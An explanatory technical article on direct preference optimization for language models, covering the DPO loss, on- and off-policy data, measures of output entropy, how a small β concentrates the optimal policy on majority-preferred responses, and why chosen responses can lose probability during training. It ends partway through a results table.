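# Entropy loss and likelihood displacement in direct preference optimization

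## How DPO works and what entropy measures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one response to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a separate reward model to these preferences and then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses. DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor any sampling during training, and developers adopted it widely.

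During DPO, the probability of the preferred responses often falls even as the training loss improves, an effect known as likelihood displacement. The model's output can also lose entropy, meaning that it becomes more concentrated and repeated samples resemble one another. These are separate quantities, and the first change does not necessarily cause the second. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the loss constrains and which texts a given entropy figure covers.

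### The loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

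Before DPO a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. A frozen copy of the model at that point serves as the reference model. Each training item is a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. With π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

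and training minimizes its average over all pairs.

The first fraction is the chosen response's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference model. The second is the same ratio for the rejected response. The margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the square bracket equals the model's margin minus the reference model's margin. The setting β multiplies this difference, and the logistic function σ converts the result into the model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it shrinks as the probability approaches 1. At the first update, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

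β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. To bring the judge's implied preference to 0.9, β times the bracket has to reach 2.2. With β at 0.5 the margin must widen by 4.4 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms); with β at 0.1 it must widen by 22. A small β therefore leaves room for much larger departures from the reference model.

The loss contains only a difference because one term of the reward cancels. In the older method, training maximizes the model's reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues rewrote the reward of a response as β times a log-ratio like those above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Calculating that term would require summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of pairwise choice, uses only the difference between two rewards,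 so the term cancels. This reduces the computation DPO needs, and it also means that the loss on a pair contains no term for any response outside the pair.

Each update pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, with equal weight. The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the model's margin grows past the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The downward push is called the negative gradient. Both pushes act on parameters that all responses share, so the chosen response's probability may not rise despite the upward push.

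### Who wrote the responses, and when

A response is on-policy if the model in training produced it, and off-policy if it came from somewhere else, such as a human writer or a stronger model. Offline and online describe when the responses are produced. In offline training, the responses exist before the first update and stay fixed, while in online training, the model writes new ones at every step.

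In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated responses with a copy of the model that they synchronized with the model in training every s updates. Fully online training has s = 1 and offline training has s = ∞. They also tested intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates, which they call semi-online.

The two distinctions are easy to run together because most offline datasets are also off-policy. The original DPO recipe shows that they can come apart. It samples both responses from the reference model, which is also the model's starting point, and collects the preference labels before training begins. The data are offline, yet at the first update they are on-policy. A few hundred updates later the model has moved and the same responses have gone stale: they are samples from a distribution that the model no longer has. Responses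 from a different model, by contrast, are off-policy from the beginning. An experiment that compares online DPO with offline DPO on another model's responses has thus changed two things at once. (Rafailov and colleagues were aware of the mismatch. Where the model behind a public dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen responses.)

Papers differ in how they use "offline", "online" and "on-policy". *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes standard DPO data as both offline and off-policy, and notes that methods that collect a fresh batch after each model update are, strictly, only partially online. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimization between fixed offline pairs and fully on-policy reinforcement learning. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) uses a much looser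 definition, under which a response counts as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, whoever wrote it. The paper also argues that the gradient vanishes on responses the reference model would never produce. This is hard to reconcile with the start of training, when every pair has the weight β/2 however improbable its responses are.

### Four ways to measure spread

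The entropy of a distribution is the sum of −p log p over its outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely; for four outcomes the maximum is log 4, or 1.39 nats. For language models, the difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome.

**Token entropy** is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in a text. It takes little compute, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that a single generation is enough. The value depends on the text used. Measuring it on the model's own samples shows how uncertain the model is when it writes, whereas a fixed set of chosen responses shows its uncertainty on text it might never generate.

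Lanchantin and colleagues averaged token entropy over the responses used in training. On mathematics problems, it collapsed in every training regime except offline DPO. They caution that offline DPO may also reduce entropy. Its training responses do not come from the current model, so entropy measured on them could fail to show a drop.

**Top-k entropy** is computed over only the k most likely next tokens. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) uses it with k = 10 and base-2 logarithms because it takes less compute than sampling many responses to each prompt. This measure ignores tokens ranked below the tenth, so the paper also tracks the total probability of the top ten. A drop in that total means probability is moving to less likely tokens, which top-k entropy alone would not show.

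**Sequence entropy** is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. There are too many possible responses to list, but Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) proved in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that sequence entropy, including the decision to stop, equals the expected sum of next-token entropies along responses sampled from the model. One can therefore estimate it by sampling responses, adding up the entropies along each, and averaging the sums. The identity holds only for the model's own samples, so the same sum over text from another source does not estimate the model's sequence entropy.

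**Semantic diversity** is how much responses differ in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt, converted each into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and took the mean cosine distance between pairs. A value near 0 means that all 16 have nearly the same meaning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) instead assigns each sampled story labels, such as its location, and takes the entropy over the labels. Another method is to cluster responses by meaning and count the clusters, but the count depends heavily on the clustering rule. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten responses to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. All ten fell into one cluster on 40% of the questions when the rule compared word pairs, and on 79%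 when it compared embeddings.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model chooses with equal probability at the first token between a story about a dog and a story about a cat, then writes the remaining 199 tokens with certainty. Its token entropy is only 0.0035 nats, although its samples tell two different stories. Suppose another model always tells the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 200 positions. Its token entropy is 0.69 nats and its sequence entropy is 139 nats, although every sample means the same thing.

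In trained models, token entropy and the variety of final answers can diverge in either direction. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each of several mathematics questions before and after reinforcement learning (not DPO). In one model, DAPO-32B, average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Between two other models, the one with lower token entropy gave more varied answers.

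Differences in response length can also make per-token entropy and sequence entropy move in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B on story writing. The effective number of options per token fell by 75% after tuning, from 8.7 to 2.2, but sequence entropy rose by 29%. Their figures imply that the average story grew from roughly 330 tokens to 1,100, which more than offset the drop in options per token.

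Lexical diversity is also an unreliable measure of diversity in meaning. On a creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a post-trained model used more varied wording than its base model but wrote more similar stories. A lexical score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### An example with four responses

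Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one, and two others, A and B, that appear in no preference pair. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The table shows two possible outcomes of DPO training with β = 0.1.

| | Start | Even spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
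| A | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Sequence entropy (nats) | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.635 |

At both end points, the probability of the chosen response has dropped from 0.60 to 0.40. The rejected response has dropped proportionally more, so the chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, up from three times. The margin has widened by log(10/3), or 1.20 nats, at both end points, so the loss has fallen equally at both. But entropy has risen at one and fallen at the other. This difference comes entirely from A and B, which do not enter the loss.

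Entropy can also fall without displacement. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.06 give the same tenfold ratio and the same loss of 0.635. The probability of the chosen response has risen, and entropy has fallen to 0.72 nats, lower than at either end point in the table.

*C2-DPO* (2025) states that minimizing a DPO-style loss places only one constraint on two unknown probabilities, so both can rise until they sum to one, or fall towards zero, without changing the loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination and traces it to an oversimplified regularizer, the part of the objective that should keep the model near its reference. The complete regularizer covers all responses and removes this underdetermination, but it requires too much computation to evaluate exactly.

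There is some direct evidence that probability moves to responses outside the pairs. In a toy problem with eight possible responses, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports a case in which DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was absent from the preference data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses in a language model and found that it declined steadily during DPO. The paper infers that irrelevant or inconsistent responses became more likely, but the decline shows only that probability left the pair, not whether it went to nonsense or to good answers with different wording.

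The four-response example is unrealistic because a real response of several hundred tokens starts with a minute probability, so any single pair can lose only a negligible amount. The same update matters through its effect on the next-token distributions, where the probabilities are large and many responses share each one. Entropy can rise if the probability that some tokens lose spreads across many alternatives, but it falls if most of that probability goes to the token that was already most likely, as in the squeezing effect. To tell these cases apart, we need to know where the lost probability went, not only that the chosen response became less likely.

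## The concentration that the DPO objective itself asks for

The DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the preference pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it from an objective that does. That objective has a single optimum, where a short formula gives the probability of every response. At commonly used values of β, this optimum is often far more concentrated than the reference model, so even perfect training could reduce entropy.

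### The policy at the optimum

Call the model's distribution over responses its policy, π. For a given prompt x, the goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback is the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

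The first term is the average reward r of the model's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers.

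To find the optimum, divide the objective by −β. The task is then to minimize the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals the average of log[π / (π_ref exp(r/β))]. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions match, the optimum is π\*.

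Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the optimal policy, the odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 and the policy stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward.

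DPO has the same optimum in the ideal case where the pairs cover every response and the labels give the exact share of raters who prefer each one.

The KL penalty favours entropy, but only weakly when β is small. The negative of KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to π's responses, so the objective contains an entropy bonus with weight β. At β = 0.1, one extra nat of entropy adds as much to the objective as 0.1 units of reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters split 52.5% to 47.5%, so even a slight preference among raters can outweigh a lot of entropy.

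### Reverse KL and mode-seeking

The value of a KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The penalty above, usually called reverse KL, averages over responses from the model being trained. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses.

Suppose a target distribution gives probability 0.5 to each of two responses, and a model always produces the first. The reverse KL, from model to target, is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite because it averages over the target's responses, and the model gives one of them zero probability. Reverse KL becomes infinite when the model produces a response that the target excludes. Minimizing reverse KL therefore strongly discourages responses outside the target but can still leave out one of the target's peaks, or modes. Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering for this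 reason.

This property may not explain the loss of diversity, because it depends on which distributions the model can represent, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL settled on one peak and forward KL spread across both. When they used a distribution that could take any shape, both directions recovered both peaks. They consider language models flexible in this way, so they attribute a narrow result after successful training to a narrow target.

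Their analysis concerns reinforcement learning, where each step on the regularized objective also follows the gradient of the reverse KL to π\*. DPO has the same optimum, π\*, but follows the gradient of a loss on preference pairs. Arguments about the shape of π\* therefore carry over to DPO more safely than arguments about mode-seeking updates.

### How a small β amplifies a majority

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses, the reward gap between them is the log-odds of that preference, log[p/(1−p)]. Substituting this gap into the ratio above raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β.

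If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and 60% of raters prefer the first, the odds of preferring it are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of producing the first response rather than the second are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the first response gets 98.3% of the probability. Entropy over the two responses falls from 0.69 nats to 0.09. The first response nearly doubles in probability, so there is no likelihood displacement in this example.

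The table gives the favoured response's probability at the optimum for other majorities, again with equal reference probabilities.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.2% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

DPO reproduces the raters' split only when β = 1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the typical range as 0.01 to 0.1.

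Slocum and colleagues state the two-response result as π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. They read it as a result about social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If raters disagree because they belong to groups with different values, the optimal policy gives nearly all the probability to the majority's preferred response instead of representing the groups in proportion to their size.

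One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality, on which a population splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four answers. Their proof extends to this case if a single reward function can account for everyone's choices, with p replaced by the share of people who rank an answer first. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the formula gives the leading answer 99.996%, although 45% of the population prefers something else. (*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already traced a bias of this kind to KL regularization, and calls the extreme case preference collapse.)

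The same arithmetic applies to differences that have nothing to do with values. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem on which 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. Suppose only coordinates lead to the answer. A model that chose coordinates 40% of the time would have a 99% chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts. At the optimum for β = 0.1, again with equal reference probabilities, that chance falls to 16%.

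They also argue that when a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy would still produce one of them nearly all the time. This is too strong for true indifference, because if raters split evenly, the reward gap is zero and the synonyms keep the odds they had under the reference model. But a slight preference changes this. At β = 0.1, a 55% majority becomes 88%.

This concentration is sometimes desirable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Raters can also disagree because some of them make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset they trained on, and that much of this may be noise. When disagreement comes from mistakes, amplifying the majority helps filter them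 out, as a vote would. The formula gives the same result for both kinds of disagreement, because it contains only the share p and not the reason for it.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward and describes the penalty as only opposing the collapse. The formula supports the second account in one respect, because when all rewards are equal the optimum is the reference model, so the penalty alone does not concentrate probability. Slocum and colleagues' objection is better described as a lack of control. A single β sets both the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model, so one cannot strengthen either without the other. Their training method weights the two separately.

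### When the optimum has a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues' result is conditional, although their paper's title suggests that collapse is unavoidable. They call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability, and they work out when the optimum is multimodal.

If two responses have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the reward gap. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning, where the better response is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. That figure does not apply to typical DPO training, where β is usually a hundred times larger. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes the better response 2.7 times as likely, which gives it 73% of the pair's combined probability.

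If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential equals 1 and their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is the usual situation when a program checks the answers and gives every correct one the same reward. If supervised fine-tuning has made one correct solution fifty times as likely as another, the optimum preserves that factor of fifty. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point, that DPO does not repair concentration the reference model already has.

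GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. This only partly fits the theory. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on the less likely answer, and something in the training process must also have contributed. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so it is not direct evidence about DPO.

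The remaining case, in which both rewards and reference probabilities differ, is the most informative about β. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum when the reward gap equals β times the gap in reference log-probability. With a larger β, the response with the higher reference probability is more likely, and with a smaller β, the one with the higher reward is. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, the formula put the crossover at β = 0.132, and the more likely response switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

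The optimum can therefore have more entropy than the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one response 95% and the other 5%, and 60% of raters prefer the rarer one. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives the rarer response 75%, and entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.56 nats. The two responses are equally likely at β = 0.138. At β = 0.01, the rarer response has nearly all the probability and entropy is close to zero. The objective concentrates the distribution most reliably when the response raters prefer is already at least as likely as its rivals, or when β is very small.

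### When one response always wins

The discussion so far has assumed that raters disagree at least a little. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered the case where every rater prefers the same response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference has a probability of exactly 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the losing response has a probability of zero at the optimum, however large β is. In their words, the regularization becomes "weaker and weaker the more deterministic the preferences".

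This follows from the DPO loss. When labels conflict, some comparisons push the margin up and others push it down, and the two eventually balance. In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1, this happens once the margin has widened by 4.05 nats. Each comparison the favoured response won then pushes with a weight of 0.4β and each one it lost pushes back with 0.6β, but the wins are 1.5 times as common, so the totals are equal. If all the labels agree, nothing pushes back, and the loss keeps falling however wide the margin gets.

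Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous.

They demonstrated the effect with three possible responses and one comparison per pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. They trained a three-parameter softmax policy for 18,000 steps and repeated this with ten random seeds. DPO moved all the probability to A at every regularization strength they tried. Conversely, DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. They expect this second problem to be much more common in real data, because when a small dataset is drawn from a huge space of responses, many responses never win.

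Older methods may suffer less from this problem because they train a separate reward model. That model usually underfits such data, partly because developers regularize it, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial defence, and their alternative loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target.

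β still matters in a run that stops early, since a smaller β requires a wider margin for the same improvement in the loss. It just no longer affects where unlimited training would end.

### Why full support is not enough

One objection to this account is that a KL penalty rules out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action positive probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution. The proof is sound for finite rewards, since each probability under π\* is a product of positive numbers.

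But a distribution can give every response some probability and still have almost no entropy. In the 80% case at β = 0.1, the minority response has a probability of about one in a million, and the entropy over the two responses is 0.000014 nats. Any language model with finite logits has full support, however narrow its output, because a softmax gives every token a positive probability.

A more useful guarantee is that if the best and worst responses differ in reward by R, no response's probability at the optimum can fall below exp(−R/β) times its reference probability. With R = 2, this lower bound is about two billionths of the reference probability when β = 0.1 and 14% of it when β = 1. When one response always wins, R is infinite and the lower bound is zero.

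The penalty therefore preserves diversity compared with pure reward maximization, which would put all the probability on the highest-reward responses. The resulting policy may still be less diverse than the reference model or the raters' preferences.

### From the optimum to actual training

All of these results assume a policy that can represent any distribution over responses and a dataset that determines the reward of every response, but actual DPO runs have neither. As in the earlier example with four responses, pairs that omit some responses leave the probabilities of those responses undetermined, so many policies reach the same loss and at most one of them is the optimum of the regularized objective. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that data almost always contain too few constraints to determine a single policy, and that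 the KL term then fails to regularize the policy.

We therefore cannot predict entropy from the optimum without assuming how the model generalizes to responses that were not in the training pairs. If the model also learns from the pairs which of these other responses people would prefer, it may approach π\*. If not, it can reach the same loss with higher or lower entropy.

Training can also stop short of π\* or go past it. For the 60–40 pair at β = 0.1, the margin has to widen by 4.05 nats, which is only about 0.02 nats per token if the responses are 200 tokens long. A short run might not get that far. But if the dataset contains the pair only once, with one label, the weight on the update is still 80% of its initial value when the margin has widened by 4.05 nats, and further passes over the data would widen it more. The final margin depends on the learning rate, the number of passes, and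 how an update on one response changes the probabilities of all the others.

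## Why the chosen response can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The same definition applies to a single pair.

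Several 2024 papers had already reported that the chosen response can lose probability: *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues), *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan and colleagues), *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang and colleagues), *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues). In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that both responses lost probability when they trained Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, on the AlpacaFarm preference dataset. When they trained the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which pairs responses from models of different ability, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. They suspected that the amount of data, the capacity of the model and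 the similarity of the two responses all matter, but they changed the model and the dataset together, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point to supervised fine-tuning as a cause. If that stage fits the chosen responses perfectly, the reference model's distribution matches their distribution in the dataset and gives them the highest possible average log-probability. Any change to that distribution during DPO then lowers the average, by KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). Tajwar and colleagues reply that ordinary training does not fit the chosen responses perfectly, yet these responses often lose probability anyway.

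### Why independent logits rule it out

The loss permits displacement, but it does not explain why displacement happens when every update pushes the chosen response up. In the simplest case, it cannot happen. Suppose each response is a single token, the dataset has one pair, and training can adjust every token's logit independently. Raising the log-probability of the chosen token c means raising its logit and lowering every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Lowering the log-probability of the rejected token r does the reverse, with the same proportions. These softmax terms cancel when we subtract one log-probability from the other, which leaves, for the logit z_j of any token j,

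$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\Big[\log \pi(c) - \log \pi(r)\Big] = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } j = c \\ -1 & \text{if } j = r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each update therefore raises the chosen logit by some amount δ, lowers the rejected logit by δ, and leaves the others unchanged. The odds of the chosen token against the rejected one grow by a factor of exp(2δ), and its odds against every other token grow by exp(δ). Because its odds increase against every other token, its probability must rise, whatever the size of the step.

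In the earlier example with four responses, the chosen response's probability fell from 0.60 to 0.40 as the margin widened by 1.20 nats. If the logits were independent, the same change in the margin would raise it to 0.78. The two responses outside the pair would each fall from 0.10 to 0.07, and entropy would fall from 1.09 to 0.77 nats.

Razin and colleagues prove an equivalent result for a network. A language model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. It then computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding vector. If the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the unembeddings are trained, the chosen token's probability never falls. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that the squeezing effect does not fully explain displacement, because in this setting the upward push on the chosen token offsets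 the squeezing.

If the logits in every context were independent, the chosen response's probability would rise for longer responses too. The two responses share a context up to the first token where they differ, and the same cancellation applies there. After that token, their contexts differ, and the chosen response's later tokens would receive only an upward push. But a real model uses the same parameters for every token in every context. Nothing in the rejected response's contexts cancels the downward push on its later tokens, and through the shared parameters that push can also lower the chosen response's probability.

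### When a prompt has several pairs

A response can also lose probability because it appears in more than one comparison. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed a single gradient step in this case. They compare two numbers for each response y: P(y), the probability that it wins a comparison in the data, and P_θ(y), the probability of winning that the current model implies. With f(y) for β times the log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, their result is

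$$f_{t+1}(y) - f_t(y) \approx 2\alpha \; p(y)\,\big[P(y) - P_\theta(y)\big]\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}(y)\right)^2$$

where α is the learning rate and p(y) measures how often the prompt and response appear in the data. A response rises if it wins more often than the model implies and falls if it wins less often. The change grows with the gap and with the number of appearances.

At the first update, the implied win rate is 50% for every comparison, so a response's probability rises if it wins more than half of its comparisons. Later, it rises only if the response wins more often than the model's current implied rate. If a response wins 60% of the time but its implied rate has reached 70%, the next update lowers its probability, even though most raters prefer it. The same balance between actual and implied win rates stops the margin from growing when labels conflict.

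The theorem also states that a response absent from the data keeps its probability. This cannot be exactly true, because probabilities must sum to one. In the four-response example with independent logits, the two absent responses kept their logits but still lost probability. The theorem is better read as a statement about logits. A response whose logit rises slightly can still become less likely if another response's logit rises much faster.

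In most datasets, each response appears only once. A chosen response then has a win rate of 100%, which is higher than any value the model can imply, so the theorem predicts that its probability will always rise. Kim and colleagues tested this prediction. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. Unrelated responses barely changed in probability, while one similar in meaning to the chosen response also gained. But after one step on a batch of pairs, many chosen responses lost probability.

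They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which allow an update on one response to change the probability of another. The formula omits this effect because it contains the squared derivative of y's own log-ratio but no products of the derivatives of two different responses, which would account for shared parameters.

Razin and colleagues analyse one form of this interaction, for single-token responses to different prompts. If the hidden embeddings of prompts A and B have a positive inner product, as they did for every pair of prompts in one dataset they checked, training on A lowers the probability of B's chosen token in two cases. In the first, one prompt's chosen token is the other's rejected token. In the second, there is no such conflict, but the model, when given B, already considers A's chosen token more likely than A's rejected token. Training on A then makes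 A's chosen token more likely on B too, which takes probability from B's chosen token. This may partly explain why, in a simplified problem studied by Tajwar and colleagues, chosen responses gained probability when the dataset had few prompts and lost it when there were many.

### How token embeddings cause displacement

Displacement can occur even with one prompt and one pair, once the hidden embedding can change. The softmax terms cancel here too, so the update moves the hidden embedding in the direction W_c − W_r, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A token z gains in proportion to the inner product of its own unembedding with that difference:

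$$\Delta z\text{'s logit} \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle$$

For the chosen token, this equals ‖W_c‖² − ⟨W_c, W_r⟩. If the two unembeddings are similar, the second term nearly cancels or even exceeds the first, so the chosen token gains little or loses. Other tokens may align better with W_c − W_r and gain more.

A one-dimensional example shows how the tokens that gain probability can include words of opposite meaning. Suppose each word's unembedding is a single number for how negative the word is, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words. The logit of "Never" falls by 2 units, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1, so the margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended. If these are the only three tokens, the probability of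 "No" falls whenever "Yes" is more than half as likely as "Never".

Training a real model also updates the unembeddings, which favours the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues measured the components of W_c − W_r parallel and perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding. The perpendicular component was larger for all six combinations of model and token pair they examined. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular component was 3.14 and the parallel component 0.16, but for "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B the two were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67.

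### Training on a single prompt

To test this account, Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked for a one-token answer to whether they would say it. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps at β = 0.1. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answer tokens and discarded runs in which the loss ever increased.

The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column, taken from the paper's more detailed results, compares step 100 with the start of training.

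| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall | Change by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | below +0.02 |
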